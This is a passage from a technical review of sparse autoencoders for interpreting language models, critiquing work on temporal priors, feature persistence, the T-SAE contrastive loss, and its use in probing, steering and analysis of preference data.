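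Allowing more features to be active at once does not guarantee an orderly code either. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial mixtures of known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. A small, fixed group of features represented each manifold best when about four features were active. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds across unrelated groups of features. With many more, redundant features fired at each point and individual features became less specific.

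The version of *Priors in Time* published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 keeps Proposition 4.1 and its corollary. It omits Proposition 4.2 and the days-of-the-week example, but still suggests that activations too dense for the budget may explain feature splitting.

### Why the codes can still be correlated

A prior describes the codes before any data are observed. The codes of a trained SAE also depend on the activations, which are correlated because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. If two neighbouring activations are identical, their codes are identical too, whatever the prior. Luo and colleagues observe that the features of standard SAEs show temporal structure, although the SAE does not model it explicitly.

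The prior matters less when the evidence is stronger. In the earlier example of spurious localization, an L1 penalty with λ = 2 switched off a feature for English wherever its component fell below 1. If the components at three successive tokens are 3.0, 2.8 and 3.1, the strengths are 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and the feature stays on. So if an SAE is trained on shuffled tokens and then run on ordered text, its codes can still show that a feature stays on with probability 0.98, even though the training loss did not use this regularity.

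The corollary about sparsity is also weaker for some SAEs than for others. TopK cannot use more features at later tokens if their activations contain more, but BatchTopK can. With a budget of 20 features per token on average, it could use 15 in the first half of each document and 25 in the second. Bussmann and colleagues found much larger differences between individual tokens. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can also vary the number of features they use per token. An i.i.d. prior on the number of active features doesn't prevent this, because the activations determine how many features the encoder switches on.

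In one step of the derivation, Lubana and colleagues make BatchTopK look more rigid than it is by giving it a prior that penalises each token for the distance between its number of active features and K. The constraint limits only the average number of active features per token, so no token has to be close to K. Rewritten directly as a penalty, it adds the same amount for every active feature, as JumpReLU's penalty does.

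A different limitation of Proposition 4.2 is that it does not involve time. Shuffling the tokens does not change the set of activations, so the manifold and the support switching stay the same. "Nearby" in the proposition means close together in activation space, and two adjacent words in a text can be far apart there. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a case without any sequence, in which ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller part of it.

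Lubana and colleagues connect the proposition to time by also claiming that context accumulates over a text until the activations have more dimensions than the budget allows. This claim about language models needs supporting measurements. Even if it is true, the remedy need not be temporal. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* applies the sparsity penalty to groups of features, so several directions belonging to one feature can be active together.

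### Choosing between equally good dictionaries

Despite these objections, the loss is still invariant to reordering, which matters in practice when several dictionaries fit the activations equally well. Suppose one dictionary has a single "physics" feature that stays on throughout a 50-token passage. Another has two features with the same direction as the first, and its encoder activates one or the other depending on the current word. Both dictionaries use one feature at each token, with the same strength and reconstruction error, so their losses are equal. If the switching between the two features is unpredictable, recording which one is active at each token takes up to 50 extra bits for the passage. A loss that accounted for persistence would be lower for the first dictionary.

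In practice, the SAE loss may even be lower for the second, because its two directions can adapt to the words on which they fire and so slightly reduce the reconstruction error. The duplicate takes up a place in the dictionary that another feature could have used, but this drawback is unrelated to persistence.

Mencattini and colleagues tested whether a prior that links neighbours helps recover the right features. They divide each image patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble that of neighbouring patches, and a local-detail part, which should differ from that of its neighbours. The second part is meant to keep the method from smoothing away edges and small objects. On synthetic data with known features, their method recovered the features better than the corresponding standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, its features matched concepts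 and image regions better, but it reconstructed fine detail less well. The method's encoder also uses the neighbouring patches, so the gain can't be credited to the new loss alone.

For language, an earlier version of *Priors in Time* linked the mismatch between SAE priors and activations to poorer recovery of concepts and to reconstructions that get worse over time. Proposition 4.1 does not predict the size of either effect, which depends on how often the activation at one token leaves a feature's state uncertain and how much earlier tokens would reduce that uncertainty. The remedy in *Priors in Time*, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of each activation, and assumes independence only for the sparse code of the remainder.

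## How strongly activations and features depend on earlier tokens (November 2025 to July 2026)

The prior behind the standard SAE loss treats the codes at different tokens as independent. Two groups have measured how inaccurate this assumption is for language models. In November 2025, *Priors in Time* reported measurements of whole activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model. In July 2026, Luo and colleagues published measurements of single features of standard SAEs. Both groups used text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, academic papers and code.

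### The number of directions in use at each position

Lubana and colleagues first tested whether activations vary in more directions late in a text than early on. They found existing estimators of intrinsic dimension too slow or unsuited to this data, so they defined their own. It takes the activations at position t from M different texts, scales each to length one, and compares every pair:

$$\hat d_t=\left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(x_t^{(i)}\cdot x_t^{(j)}\big)^2\right]^{-1}$$

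The dot product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, so the estimate is one divided by the average squared similarity. If the activation at position t always lies along one of k perpendicular directions, all equally likely, then two texts share a direction with probability 1/k. Their squared similarity is one if they share a direction and zero otherwise, so the average is 1/k and the estimate is k. If the directions are unequal, the largest ones dominate. With half of the total along one direction and the rest spread evenly over 50 others, the estimate is only 3.9.

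In both models, the estimate rose steadily with position. For comparison, Lubana and colleagues made a stationary surrogate by shuffling the activations within each text. The surrogate's estimate stayed nearly constant, which was guaranteed apart from sampling noise because shuffling gives every position the same distribution.

The estimate measures how much activations differ between texts, which can grow without any change in the number of features in each activation. In the first example, if k is 10 at the fifth token and 100 at the five-hundredth, the estimate rises tenfold, although each activation still needs only one feature. Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become denser over a text and need more concepts to explain them, but this does not follow directly from a rising estimate.

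The calculation does not subtract the mean activation, so a component that all texts share also affects the estimate. If the average cosine similarity between texts is c, the estimate cannot exceed 1/c². If c fell from 0.5 to 0.25, this limit would rise from 4 to 16. The similarity probably falls to some extent near the beginning of a text. If every text opens with the same start marker, the activations there are identical and the estimate is exactly 1, so the activations can only diverge after that point.

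The rise still contradicts the assumption that codes have the same distribution at every position, but it doesn't establish that later tokens need a larger sparsity budget. Running a BatchTopK SAE and counting its active features at each position would test that more directly.

### Similarity to recent tokens

The second measurement compares activations within the same text. Lubana and colleagues chose evenly spaced tokens and computed the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the activations 5 to 20 positions earlier, which they call autocorrelation. In both models, it depended on where the pair was in the text as well as on the distance between the two tokens. In a stationary process, it would depend only on the distance.

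The surrogate for this test replaces the similarity at each distance with its average over all positions. For example, if activations ten tokens apart have a similarity of 0.3 early in a text and 0.5 later, the surrogate might have 0.4 throughout. The surrogate shows what a stationary pattern would look like but does not test whether the real pattern could have arisen by chance.

The measurement also cannot show whether the non-stationarity comes from the model or from the text. Documents often open with a title, a list of names or a licence notice, which may have different statistics from the paragraphs that follow. The cause does not affect the argument about the prior, since an SAE has to encode the activations either way, but it matters for the further claim that the model accumulates context as it processes the text.

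### The share of an activation in the span of earlier ones

The largest number in *Priors in Time* comes from a third measurement. For each text, Lubana and colleagues took the w activations before position t and found the span of these vectors, which is everything that weighted sums of them can produce. They then projected x_t onto this span, which gives the closest point to x_t within it. After subtracting the mean activation, they compared the variance of the projections across texts with the variance of the activations themselves:

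$$\text{share}(t,w)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{var}\big[(P_{t,w}\,x_t)_i\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\operatorname{var}\big[x_{t,i}\big]}$$

Here P_{t,w} is the projection and d is the number of entries in an activation. With 500 earlier tokens, the share was as high as 80%.

Any 500 vectors would capture some of this. The span of w random directions in d dimensions contains, on average, w/d of a vector's squared length. For 500 random directions, that is about 22% in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and about 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. With as many independent vectors as dimensions, the share would be 100% even if the earlier text were irrelevant. The real context captures much more than random directions do, but the difference is smaller than the 80% figure alone suggests.

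Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. If all their variance lay in 400 dimensions, 500 activations from unrelated documents would normally capture all of it. The best control would therefore use earlier activations from a different document. The plot in *Priors in Time* includes a baseline, but neither the caption nor the method description defines it.

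A large share also does not mean that the past predicts x_t. The projection's weights, up to 500 per activation, are fitted using the activation itself, whereas a forecast would have to set them beforehand. Lubana and colleagues trained a model closer to a forecast, which keeps the attention-based prediction from Temporal Feature Analysis and leaves out the sparse code for the remainder. It explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. It is still not a pure forecast, because the current activation affects which earlier tokens receive attention. The model also has much less freedom than the projection, so 29–40% is not an upper limit on what the past could predict.

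### How long the signal for one feature lasts

Luo and colleagues point out that two texts can have the same correlation between whole activations because of different features. They therefore measured persistence one feature at a time, in layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each model they trained a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 16,384 features and a budget of 20 active features per token. They trained the SAEs on shuffled tokens, so any persistence in the features comes from the activations.

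Let d_j be the direction of feature j, scaled to length one, and let p_{j,t} = d_j · x_t be the component of the activation along it. The empirical persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t+\tau}\mid z_{j,t}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\mid z_{j,t}>0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p_{j,t}\big]}$$

The denominator is how far the component exceeds its average when the feature is active. The numerator is the excess that remains τ tokens later. Suppose the component is 0.2 on average, 2.2 when the feature is active and 0.7 sixteen tokens later. The persistence at a lag of 16 is then (0.7 − 0.2)/(2.2 − 0.2) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the whole excess remains, and 0 means the component has returned to its average.

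R_j uses the component rather than the feature's strength in the code, so it can detect a signal that the SAE leaves out, for instance because of feature absorption. But another feature with a similar direction can keep the component high, so R_j does not always isolate a single concept.

As a control, Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different Pile documents so that no two neighbouring sentences came from the same source. This shuffled text keeps each sentence intact but has no continuing subject, so the difference between natural and shuffled text measures the effect of continuity beyond the sentence.

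Luo and colleagues measured persistence at lags of 1 to 512 tokens in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. At a lag of 1, median persistence was high in both natural and shuffled text. It was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens in natural text, but fell to about zero well before that in shuffled text. They summarised the decline with a power law, in which persistence is proportional to τ^−β, where τ is the lag. The exponent β was about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87–0.92 for shuffled text. According to these fits, persistence at a lag of 256 tokens would be 17% of its value at lag 1 in natural text, and less than 1% in shuffled text.

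The curve for natural text falls quickly at first and then slowly, whereas the excess in a simple on/off Markov chain shrinks by the same factor at every token. A chain that reached 17% at lag 256 would still be at about 90% at lag 16, where the power law gives 41%. The curve is a median over many features, so individual features may not follow it. Luo and colleagues found that persistence varied widely between features, which led them to an architecture that learns a separate decay rate for each one.

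The analysis may not represent rare features, because it includes only features that activated at least 256 times, with at least 64 usable activations at every lag. With a budget of 20 active features per token out of 16,384, an average feature is active on 0.12% of tokens and would take about 210,000 tokens to reach 256 activations.

The control also does not show why the signal lasts. In a file of Python code, a feature for Python may stay high because the model carries forward information about the file type from earlier tokens, or because each new line is recognizably Python. Either process would make the feature persist in natural documents but not in text whose sentences come from different sources. An experimenter could isolate the effect of earlier tokens by keeping the later text fixed and changing only what comes before it.

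### Whether earlier codes improve the reconstruction

Persistent features matter for reconstruction only if the SAE misses something that earlier codes could supply. Luo and colleagues tested this by leaving a trained SAE unchanged and adding a correction to its output:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{ctx}}=\hat{x}_t+W_{\text{dec}}\,(w_\tau\odot z_{t-\tau})$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each feature's strength τ tokens earlier is multiplied by its own weight. If the weight is 0.1 and the feature had a strength of 5, the correction adds 0.5 along that feature's direction. Luo and colleagues fitted separate weights for each lag on 200 documents, then measured how much of the squared error the correction removed on 100 others.

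| Model | SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Average weight at lag 1 | Positive weights at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 0.068 | 76% |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 0.087 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.068 | 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 0.091 | 82% |

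For the control, new weights were fitted to the same activations using earlier codes from the shuffled text. The correction made the reconstruction very slightly worse at every lag, and the average weight was within 0.001 of zero, so the improvement requires codes from the true document. Unlike the persistence control, this one also removes the rest of the sentence, so the gain at lag 1 could come entirely from words in the same phrase. The gain at lag 32 on Pythia is better evidence of longer dependence.

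The positive weights fit the earlier criticism about spurious localization. After a feature has been active, the next activation tends to contain more of the feature's direction than the SAE reconstructs, as expected if the SAE sometimes drops the feature too early. Between 9% and 24% of the weights were not positive, although some of these may be poor estimates for features that rarely appeared in the 200 documents.

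The effects are small. The BatchTopK SAE explains 73% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, so removing 0.40% of the remaining error raises that figure by about 0.1 percentage points. On Pythia, where the SAE explains 94%, the gain is about 0.05 points.

This is compatible with the much larger 80% in *Priors in Time*. The projection measures how much of x_t overlaps with earlier activations, whereas the correction measures how much earlier codes add when the SAE already has x_t as input, and x_t itself contains much of the relevant context. Strong dependence between tokens therefore need not reduce a standard SAE's accuracy much. If ignoring this dependence does harm, most of the harm would have to be in how the SAE divides the activation into features.

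The correction may still understate what an SAE could gain from context, because it uses one earlier token at a time and applies the same weight whether or not the feature is already active at the current token. Suppose a feature had a strength of 1 at the previous token. At the current token, the SAE reconstructs the feature's direction exactly in nine cases out of ten and misses a component of 0.2 in the tenth. The best fixed weight is 0.02, which removes only 10% of the squared error because it also adds a small error in the other nine cases. A correction applied only when the SAE missed the feature would remove all the error. An SAE trained with context could also learn different features, which this test does not allow.

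### Links between different features

A feature can also be informative about other features. One for an opening quotation mark makes a feature for quoted speech more likely, and one for "Dr." makes a surname more likely. Such links are part of the transition structure of a text, which includes features giving way to others as well as staying on. To test whether they help, Luo and colleagues extended the correction for the BatchTopK SAE:

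$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{ctx}}=\hat{x}_t+W_{\text{dec}}\,(w_\tau\odot z_{t-\tau}+M_\tau\,z_{t-\tau})$$

The matrix M_τ lets each earlier feature add the directions of eight others, with a learned weight for each link. Luo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the eight:

- random features
- partners, which are the features that most often activate within 16 tokens of the first one, relative to chance
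- random features that are not partners but whose directions overlap with the first feature's as much as the partners' do
- the features whose directions are closest to the first feature's

They identified the partners on 2,048 documents, fitted the corrections on 1,024 others and tested them on 256 more, with three random seeds.

The closest directions improved the reconstruction more than the partners did, and the partners were only slightly better than random features with the same overlap. Luo and colleagues had expected otherwise and conclude that the useful information from earlier tokens lies mainly along each feature's own direction. Adding features with nearly the same direction mostly refines the reconstruction along that direction. Adding them may also compensate for feature splitting, if the split features point almost the same way.

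The result supports giving each feature its own persistence before adding links between features. It is weaker evidence that such links are unimportant, because eight links per feature are only about 0.05% of those possible in a dictionary of this size. The search for partners also averaged the co-activation ratio over both directions, so it ignored which feature follows which, and a model of transitions requires that information. The search would tend to find features that share a topic.

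Reconstruction error is also poorly suited to detecting transitions. Suppose feature B is active on 1% of tokens and always comes directly after feature A. If B is strong enough for the SAE to include it in the code whenever it occurs, the SAE already reconstructs it from x_t, so knowing about A cannot reduce the error, even though A predicts B perfectly. Recording when B is active takes about 81 bits per 1,000 tokens without A and none with it. The correction can detect a transition only where the SAE has failed to reconstruct the second feature. Luo and colleagues themselves write that reconstruction alone may be a weak signal for deciding whether to model links between features.

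In another experiment, they found a clearer relation between features. They took partners from a Persistent SAE, the architecture they based on these measurements, and followed a passage on one subject with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. A feature's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. It was larger than for the feature itself, and matched random features showed no difference. But when the subject stayed the same, the new document's own words could have activated the partners, regardless of the earlier passage.

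A more direct way to test for transition structure would be to predict each token's code from the previous token's code, first using only each feature's own previous value and then adding links from other features. If the links improved predictions on new documents, they would be capturing real transitions, even if reconstruction error stayed the same.

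## Temporal SAEs and the contrastive loss between adjacent tokens (October 2025 to 2026)

Earlier tokens could help determine how an SAE divides an activation into features, even if they add little to the reconstruction. The T-SAE, which Bhalla and colleagues presented as an oral paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses earlier tokens this way, but only during training.

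### A model of slow and fast variables

Bhalla and colleagues begin with a simple model of how a speaker produces text. Each token τ_t depends on the tokens before it and on two sets of hidden variables:

$$\tau_t=\phi(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{t-1},\,h_t,\,l_t)$$

The high-level variables h_t include the topic and the speaker's intent. The low-level variables l_t describe properties of the current word, such as its grammatical gender. In a sentence about photosynthesis, "discussion of plant biology" would apply throughout, while "plural noun" would apply only to words such as "plants".

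The language model's activation is assumed to encode both sets, so that x_t = g(h_t, l_t) for some invertible function g. Two further assumptions lead to the training loss. The first, temporal consistency, is that h_t is nearly the same at any two tokens of a sequence. The second, hierarchy, is that h_t alone determines the activation to within an error ε, and l_t accounts for the rest.

These two assumptions conflict unless ε is fairly large. If two tokens have the same h, then g(h, 0) is a single point and both activations lie within ε of it, so they are at most 2ε apart. But activations also carry information about the current word, which changes at every token, so the high-level variables must change too to reconstruct the activations well. The T-SAE has a loss term for each assumption, and training trades one off against the other.

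### Two reconstructions and a comparison of neighbours

The T-SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with one inner dictionary. Its first h features are high-level and the remaining ones low-level. Bhalla and colleagues make 20% of the features high-level, which is about 3,300 in a dictionary of 16,384. The reconstruction loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_H=\big\lVert x_t-\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:h)}z_t^{(1:h)}+b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}=\big\lVert x_t-\big(W_{\text{dec}}\,z_t+b_{\text{dec}}\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

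The high-level features have to approximate the activation by themselves. The low-level features affect only the full reconstruction, where they can reduce the error that the high-level features leave.

The contrastive term uses N pairs of neighbouring tokens, shuffled so that a batch contains pairs from many texts. Let u_t^(i) be the high-level part of the code at the later token of pair i, and let s_ij be the cosine similarity between u_t^(i) and u_{t−1}^(j). The loss is

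$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The first sum measures how well the code at token t identifies which of the N candidates came just before it. The second sum measures the same thing in the other direction, from the earlier token to the later one. The total loss is the sum of both reconstruction errors over the batch plus α times the contrastive term, with α = 1.

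Suppose a batch has two pairs, one from a physics text and one from a recipe. The cosine similarity is 0.9 for true neighbours and 0.2 for mismatched tokens. The probability assigned to the correct neighbour is

$$\frac{e^{0.9}}{e^{0.9}+e^{0.2}}=\frac{2.46}{2.46+1.22}\approx 0.67$$

and its negative logarithm is 0.40. Both directions cost the same here, so the contrastive loss is about 0.81.

If the high-level code were the same for every token, all four similarities would be 1. The probability would fall to 0.5, the loss in each direction would be 0.69, and the total would rise to 1.39. The mismatched pairs therefore increase the loss for constant features. A loss that only penalised differences between neighbours would be zero for a constant code, so only the reconstruction terms could prevent the collapse.

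The mismatched pairs also affect which lasting features the T-SAE learns. Suppose each high-level code has two equally strong active features, one for English and one for the subject. Two English texts on different subjects then have a similarity of 0.5 because they share the English feature. Without that feature, their similarity would be zero. If true neighbours have identical codes, the contrastive loss in each direction is 0.47 with the English feature and 0.31 without it. The contrastive term therefore discourages a high-level feature for English when most of the batch is in English, even though such a feature was the standard example of one that should persist. It favours features that last within a text and also distinguish it from other texts.

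Cosine similarity also ignores the overall strength of a code, so doubling every high-level strength between two tokens does not change the loss. It gives most weight to the strongest features, so one strong feature can satisfy the loss while weaker ones change at every token. For example, if one feature stays at strength 10 while three features of strength 1 are replaced by three others of the same strength, the similarity is still 100/103, or 0.97.

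### The missing temperature

Many contrastive losses divide the similarities by a small number, the temperature, before taking exponentials. The loss printed in the T-SAE paper has no temperature. Bhalla and colleagues point out that SAE strengths are never negative, so the cosine similarities lie between 0 and 1. This narrow range and the lack of a temperature limit how far the loss can fall.

In a batch of N pairs, guessing at random costs log N in each direction. The best possible code has a similarity of 1 for every true pair and 0 for every mismatch, which costs

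$$\log(N-1+e)-1$$

For N = 1,000, this loss is 5.91 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), compared with 6.91 for guessing. Even a perfect code therefore improves on chance by only one nat and gives the true neighbour a probability of 0.27%. A temperature of 0.1 would raise that probability to about 96%.

The T-SAE can still learn despite the small range, because any increase in the similarity of true neighbours lowers the loss. But the small range reduces the extra weight on the most similar mismatches. The loss pushes mismatched codes apart in proportion to e^s, so a mismatch with a similarity of 0.8 counts only about twice as much as one with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, it would count about 1,100 times as much. Without a temperature, the loss puts little extra pressure on the T-SAE to separate similar subjects, such as biology and medicine. The loss is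 close to the difference between the similarity of true neighbours and the average similarity across the batch. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a linear loss of this kind for future work, because it may suit non-negative codes better and be faster to optimise.

These calculations apply to the printed formula, and code that adds a temperature would behave differently. Published versions of the loss also vary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also omits the temperature but includes only one direction of the comparison. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which retests the T-SAE as a baseline, gives the reconstruction term as (0.8 𝓛_full + 0.2 𝓛_H)/2. The high-level reconstruction then has a quarter of the weight of the full one, so training puts less pressure on the high-level features to follow the current word.

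### Probing for subject, passage and grammar

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. Each T-SAE had about 16,000 features and used BatchTopK with an average of 20 active features per token. They compared the T-SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20/80 split. The Matryoshka comparison is more informative because those SAEs differ from T-SAEs only in lacking the contrastive term.

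Training on pairs requires every batch to include a second set of activations for the preceding tokens, so fewer training examples fit in the same memory.

The main experiment tested what simple classifiers could predict from the codes. It used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with three labels for each token:

- semantics, the question's category, such as professional medicine
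- context, the particular question that the token came from
- syntax, the token's part of speech, as assigned by the language-processing library spaCy

The classifiers used 1, 5, 10 or 20 selected features, or the whole code. They predicted semantics and context more accurately from T-SAE features than from those of either other SAE, with little or no loss on syntax. Results were similar on Wikipedia and on FineFineWeb, a collection of web pages sorted by domain.

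The context result is close to what the loss trains for, because a classifier can more easily tell which question a token belongs to when codes are similar within a text and different between texts. The result still shows that this property carries over from the Pile to exam questions. The semantics test is further from the objective, but if tokens from the same question appeared in both the training and test data, a classifier could succeed by recognising individual questions. Holding out whole questions would rule this out.

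In separate tests of the two groups of features, the high-level features held more information about semantics and context than the low-level ones, but both groups held equal amounts of information about syntax. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this equal split to the Matryoshka training. The split fits the conflict between the two assumptions, since high-level features need some information about the current word to reconstruct its activation. In the Matryoshka SAE, by contrast, the first 20% of features accounted for almost all the performance on every task.

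### Reconstruction and smoothness

The smoothness score measures how abruptly features change. For a text with n′ features that activate at least once, it is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\max_t\frac{|z_{i,t}-z_{i,t-1}|}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert_2}$$

The final score is the average over many texts, and lower values mean smoother features. Dividing by the change in the activation accounts for places where the model's state changes sharply.

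| Model | SAE | FVE | Features that activate | Smoothness: all | First 20% | Remaining 80% | Autointerp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.94 | 87% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 84% | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 78% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
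| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 76% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 66% | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The contrastive term reduces explained variance by at most one percentage point. It barely changes the smoothness of the dictionary as a whole, but it makes the high-level features smoother and the low-level ones less smooth. Autointerp scores do not improve, and their standard deviation across features is 0.15–0.17, much larger than any difference between methods.

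The smoothness score is a poor measure of how long a feature stays on. Suppose the activation changes by 20 at every token. A feature with strengths 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and one with strengths 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 both have a largest jump of 3, so both score 0.15, although only the first persists. The score also falls if a feature is weaker. Slow feature analysis avoids this by giving every output the same variance.

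Other measures in the paper's appendix are more sensitive to flickering. One, based on wavelets, repeatedly averages neighbouring values to calculate the ratio of rapid to slow change. This ratio was 3.85 for the T-SAE's high-level features and 7.94 for the corresponding Matryoshka features. A similar ratio from a Fourier transform hardly distinguished them, at 0.75 and 0.77. Across the whole dictionary, the T-SAE's wavelet ratio was slightly worse than the Matryoshka SAE's, at 8.33 compared with 8.09. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the T-SAE separates slow features from fast ones than the claim that it makes features smoother overall.

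The contrastive loss did not reduce feature absorption either. On the *SAEBench* test, the average absorption fraction was 0.24 for the T-SAE and 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE. The paper's text reports fewer split features for the T-SAE, but its table shows slightly more (2.19 compared with 1.96). Both differences are small relative to the variation between features. The test uses features for a word's first letter, which would not be expected to persist across tokens, so it doesn't show whether the T-SAE fills gaps in the activation of features for a subject.

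Plots of individual features gave a clearer impression of persistence. Bhalla and colleagues made them for a text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Many of the T-SAE's eight most active features switched on or off near the boundaries between passages, while those of the other SAEs were noisier or stayed on throughout. Some T-SAE features continued into the next, unrelated passage, though four passages are too few to show how common this is. The researchers suggest that the language model retains information about the earlier text and that the T-SAE detects it.

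### What the ablations changed

Bhalla and colleagues varied the method on Pythia-160M. The accuracies are for classifiers using five features on MMLU, and all values are differences from the normal T-SAE:

| Change | FVE | High-level smoothness score | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random earlier token instead of the previous one | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
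| 50% high-level features | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% high-level features | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared difference instead of contrastive loss | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first variant, the comparison token came from up to 24 positions back. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on context, fell by 10 on syntax, and fell slightly on semantics. Adjacent tokens often belong to the same phrase, so features for that phrase can help match them. Matching more distant tokens has to rely on features that last longer. The large gain on context and the small loss on semantics suggest that these features are often specific to the passage rather than to its general subject.

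The paper labels the last variant "No Contrastive", but it still has a temporal term, α‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖², which penalises differences between neighbours without using mismatched pairs. Its high-level smoothness score is about 0.16, which is 0.07 above the T-SAE's and worse than the 0.12 of the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal term. This may be because the penalty is smallest when high-level features are weak or rarely active, and a feature that fires only occasionally still has a large jump when it does. The comparison supports the use of mismatched pairs, since penalising change alone gave rougher features and less accurate classifiers.

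### Features of rejected answers

Bhalla and colleagues tested the T-SAE on a practical problem by examining HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose between two responses from an AI assistant. Companies can use such choices to train models to avoid harmful answers, so accidental patterns in them matter. The researchers took 1,000 of the dataset's examples about harmful requests, averaged each feature's activation over each response, and looked for the features that differed most between rejected and chosen responses.

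Several of the features had an obvious connection to safety, with labels such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language", did not. Reading the examples suggested an explanation for these. When one response was harmful and the other merely unhelpful, the labellers tended to choose the unhelpful one, which was often a single irrelevant sentence. The harmful response complied with the request at greater length and often included quotations.

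The rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and the chosen ones 37.8 (p = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰). Differences in length also correlated more strongly with differences in the apparently unrelated features than with differences in the safety features. A model trained on these choices could therefore learn to prefer short answers regardless of their content. Counting tokens would have revealed the length difference without an SAE, but only if someone had thought to check.

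The comparison with other SAEs is less convincing. Bhalla and colleagues report that existing SAEs produced irrelevant features, such as "specific bicycle components". According to their figure, these came from a public Matryoshka SAE on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features. That SAE has more than 32,000 features with narrower labels, so the difference may not come from the temporal loss. The fifteen T-SAE features with the largest differences also include "the word the", "phone numbers" and "programming concepts".

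### Steering

The researchers also compared how well each dictionary could steer Gemma-2-2B. They raised a feature to one of nine strengths, from 10 to 15,000, decoded the result and added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Llama-3.3-70B then graded the generated text from 0 to 3 for coherence and for whether the feature's concept was present. The paper reports averages over 30 features, but its appendix lists 29.

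The T-SAE gave a better trade-off between the two grades than the matched Matryoshka SAE or the one from Neuronpedia, and it worked over a wider range of strengths. When the researchers steered with a feature for medical case reports, the T-SAE produced plausible case descriptions at all three strengths shown. The Matryoshka SAE produced text about magnetic fields at the lowest strength, a relevant sentence about kidney disease at the middle one, and a long string of repeated digits at the highest. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the T-SAE is well suited to steering because steering activates a feature at every token, which is normal for a feature that persists but unusual for one that marks a particular word.

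The choice of features may also explain the steering results. If the listed indices follow the 20/80 split, 22 of the 29 T-SAE features are high-level, while 15 of the 29 Matryoshka features come from the corresponding first 20%. Features early in a Matryoshka dictionary tend to be more general, with or without a temporal loss, and general features may steer more reliably. Matching the features by group would separate this effect from the effect of the contrastive term. Each dictionary also had its own description of the concept, and the researchers acknowledge that the narrower Neuronpedia descriptions may have lowered the grades of the SAE that used them.

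### Following features through reinforcement learning

In 2026, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a T-SAE to study how training problems of different difficulty change a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. The researchers called a problem easy if the initial model solved it in all eight attempts, hard if it solved it in none, and medium otherwise.

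Training on problems of medium difficulty helped most. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, averaged 30.9% on five benchmarks before training. It averaged 38.1% after training on medium problems, 33.6% after easy ones and 31.9% after hard ones.

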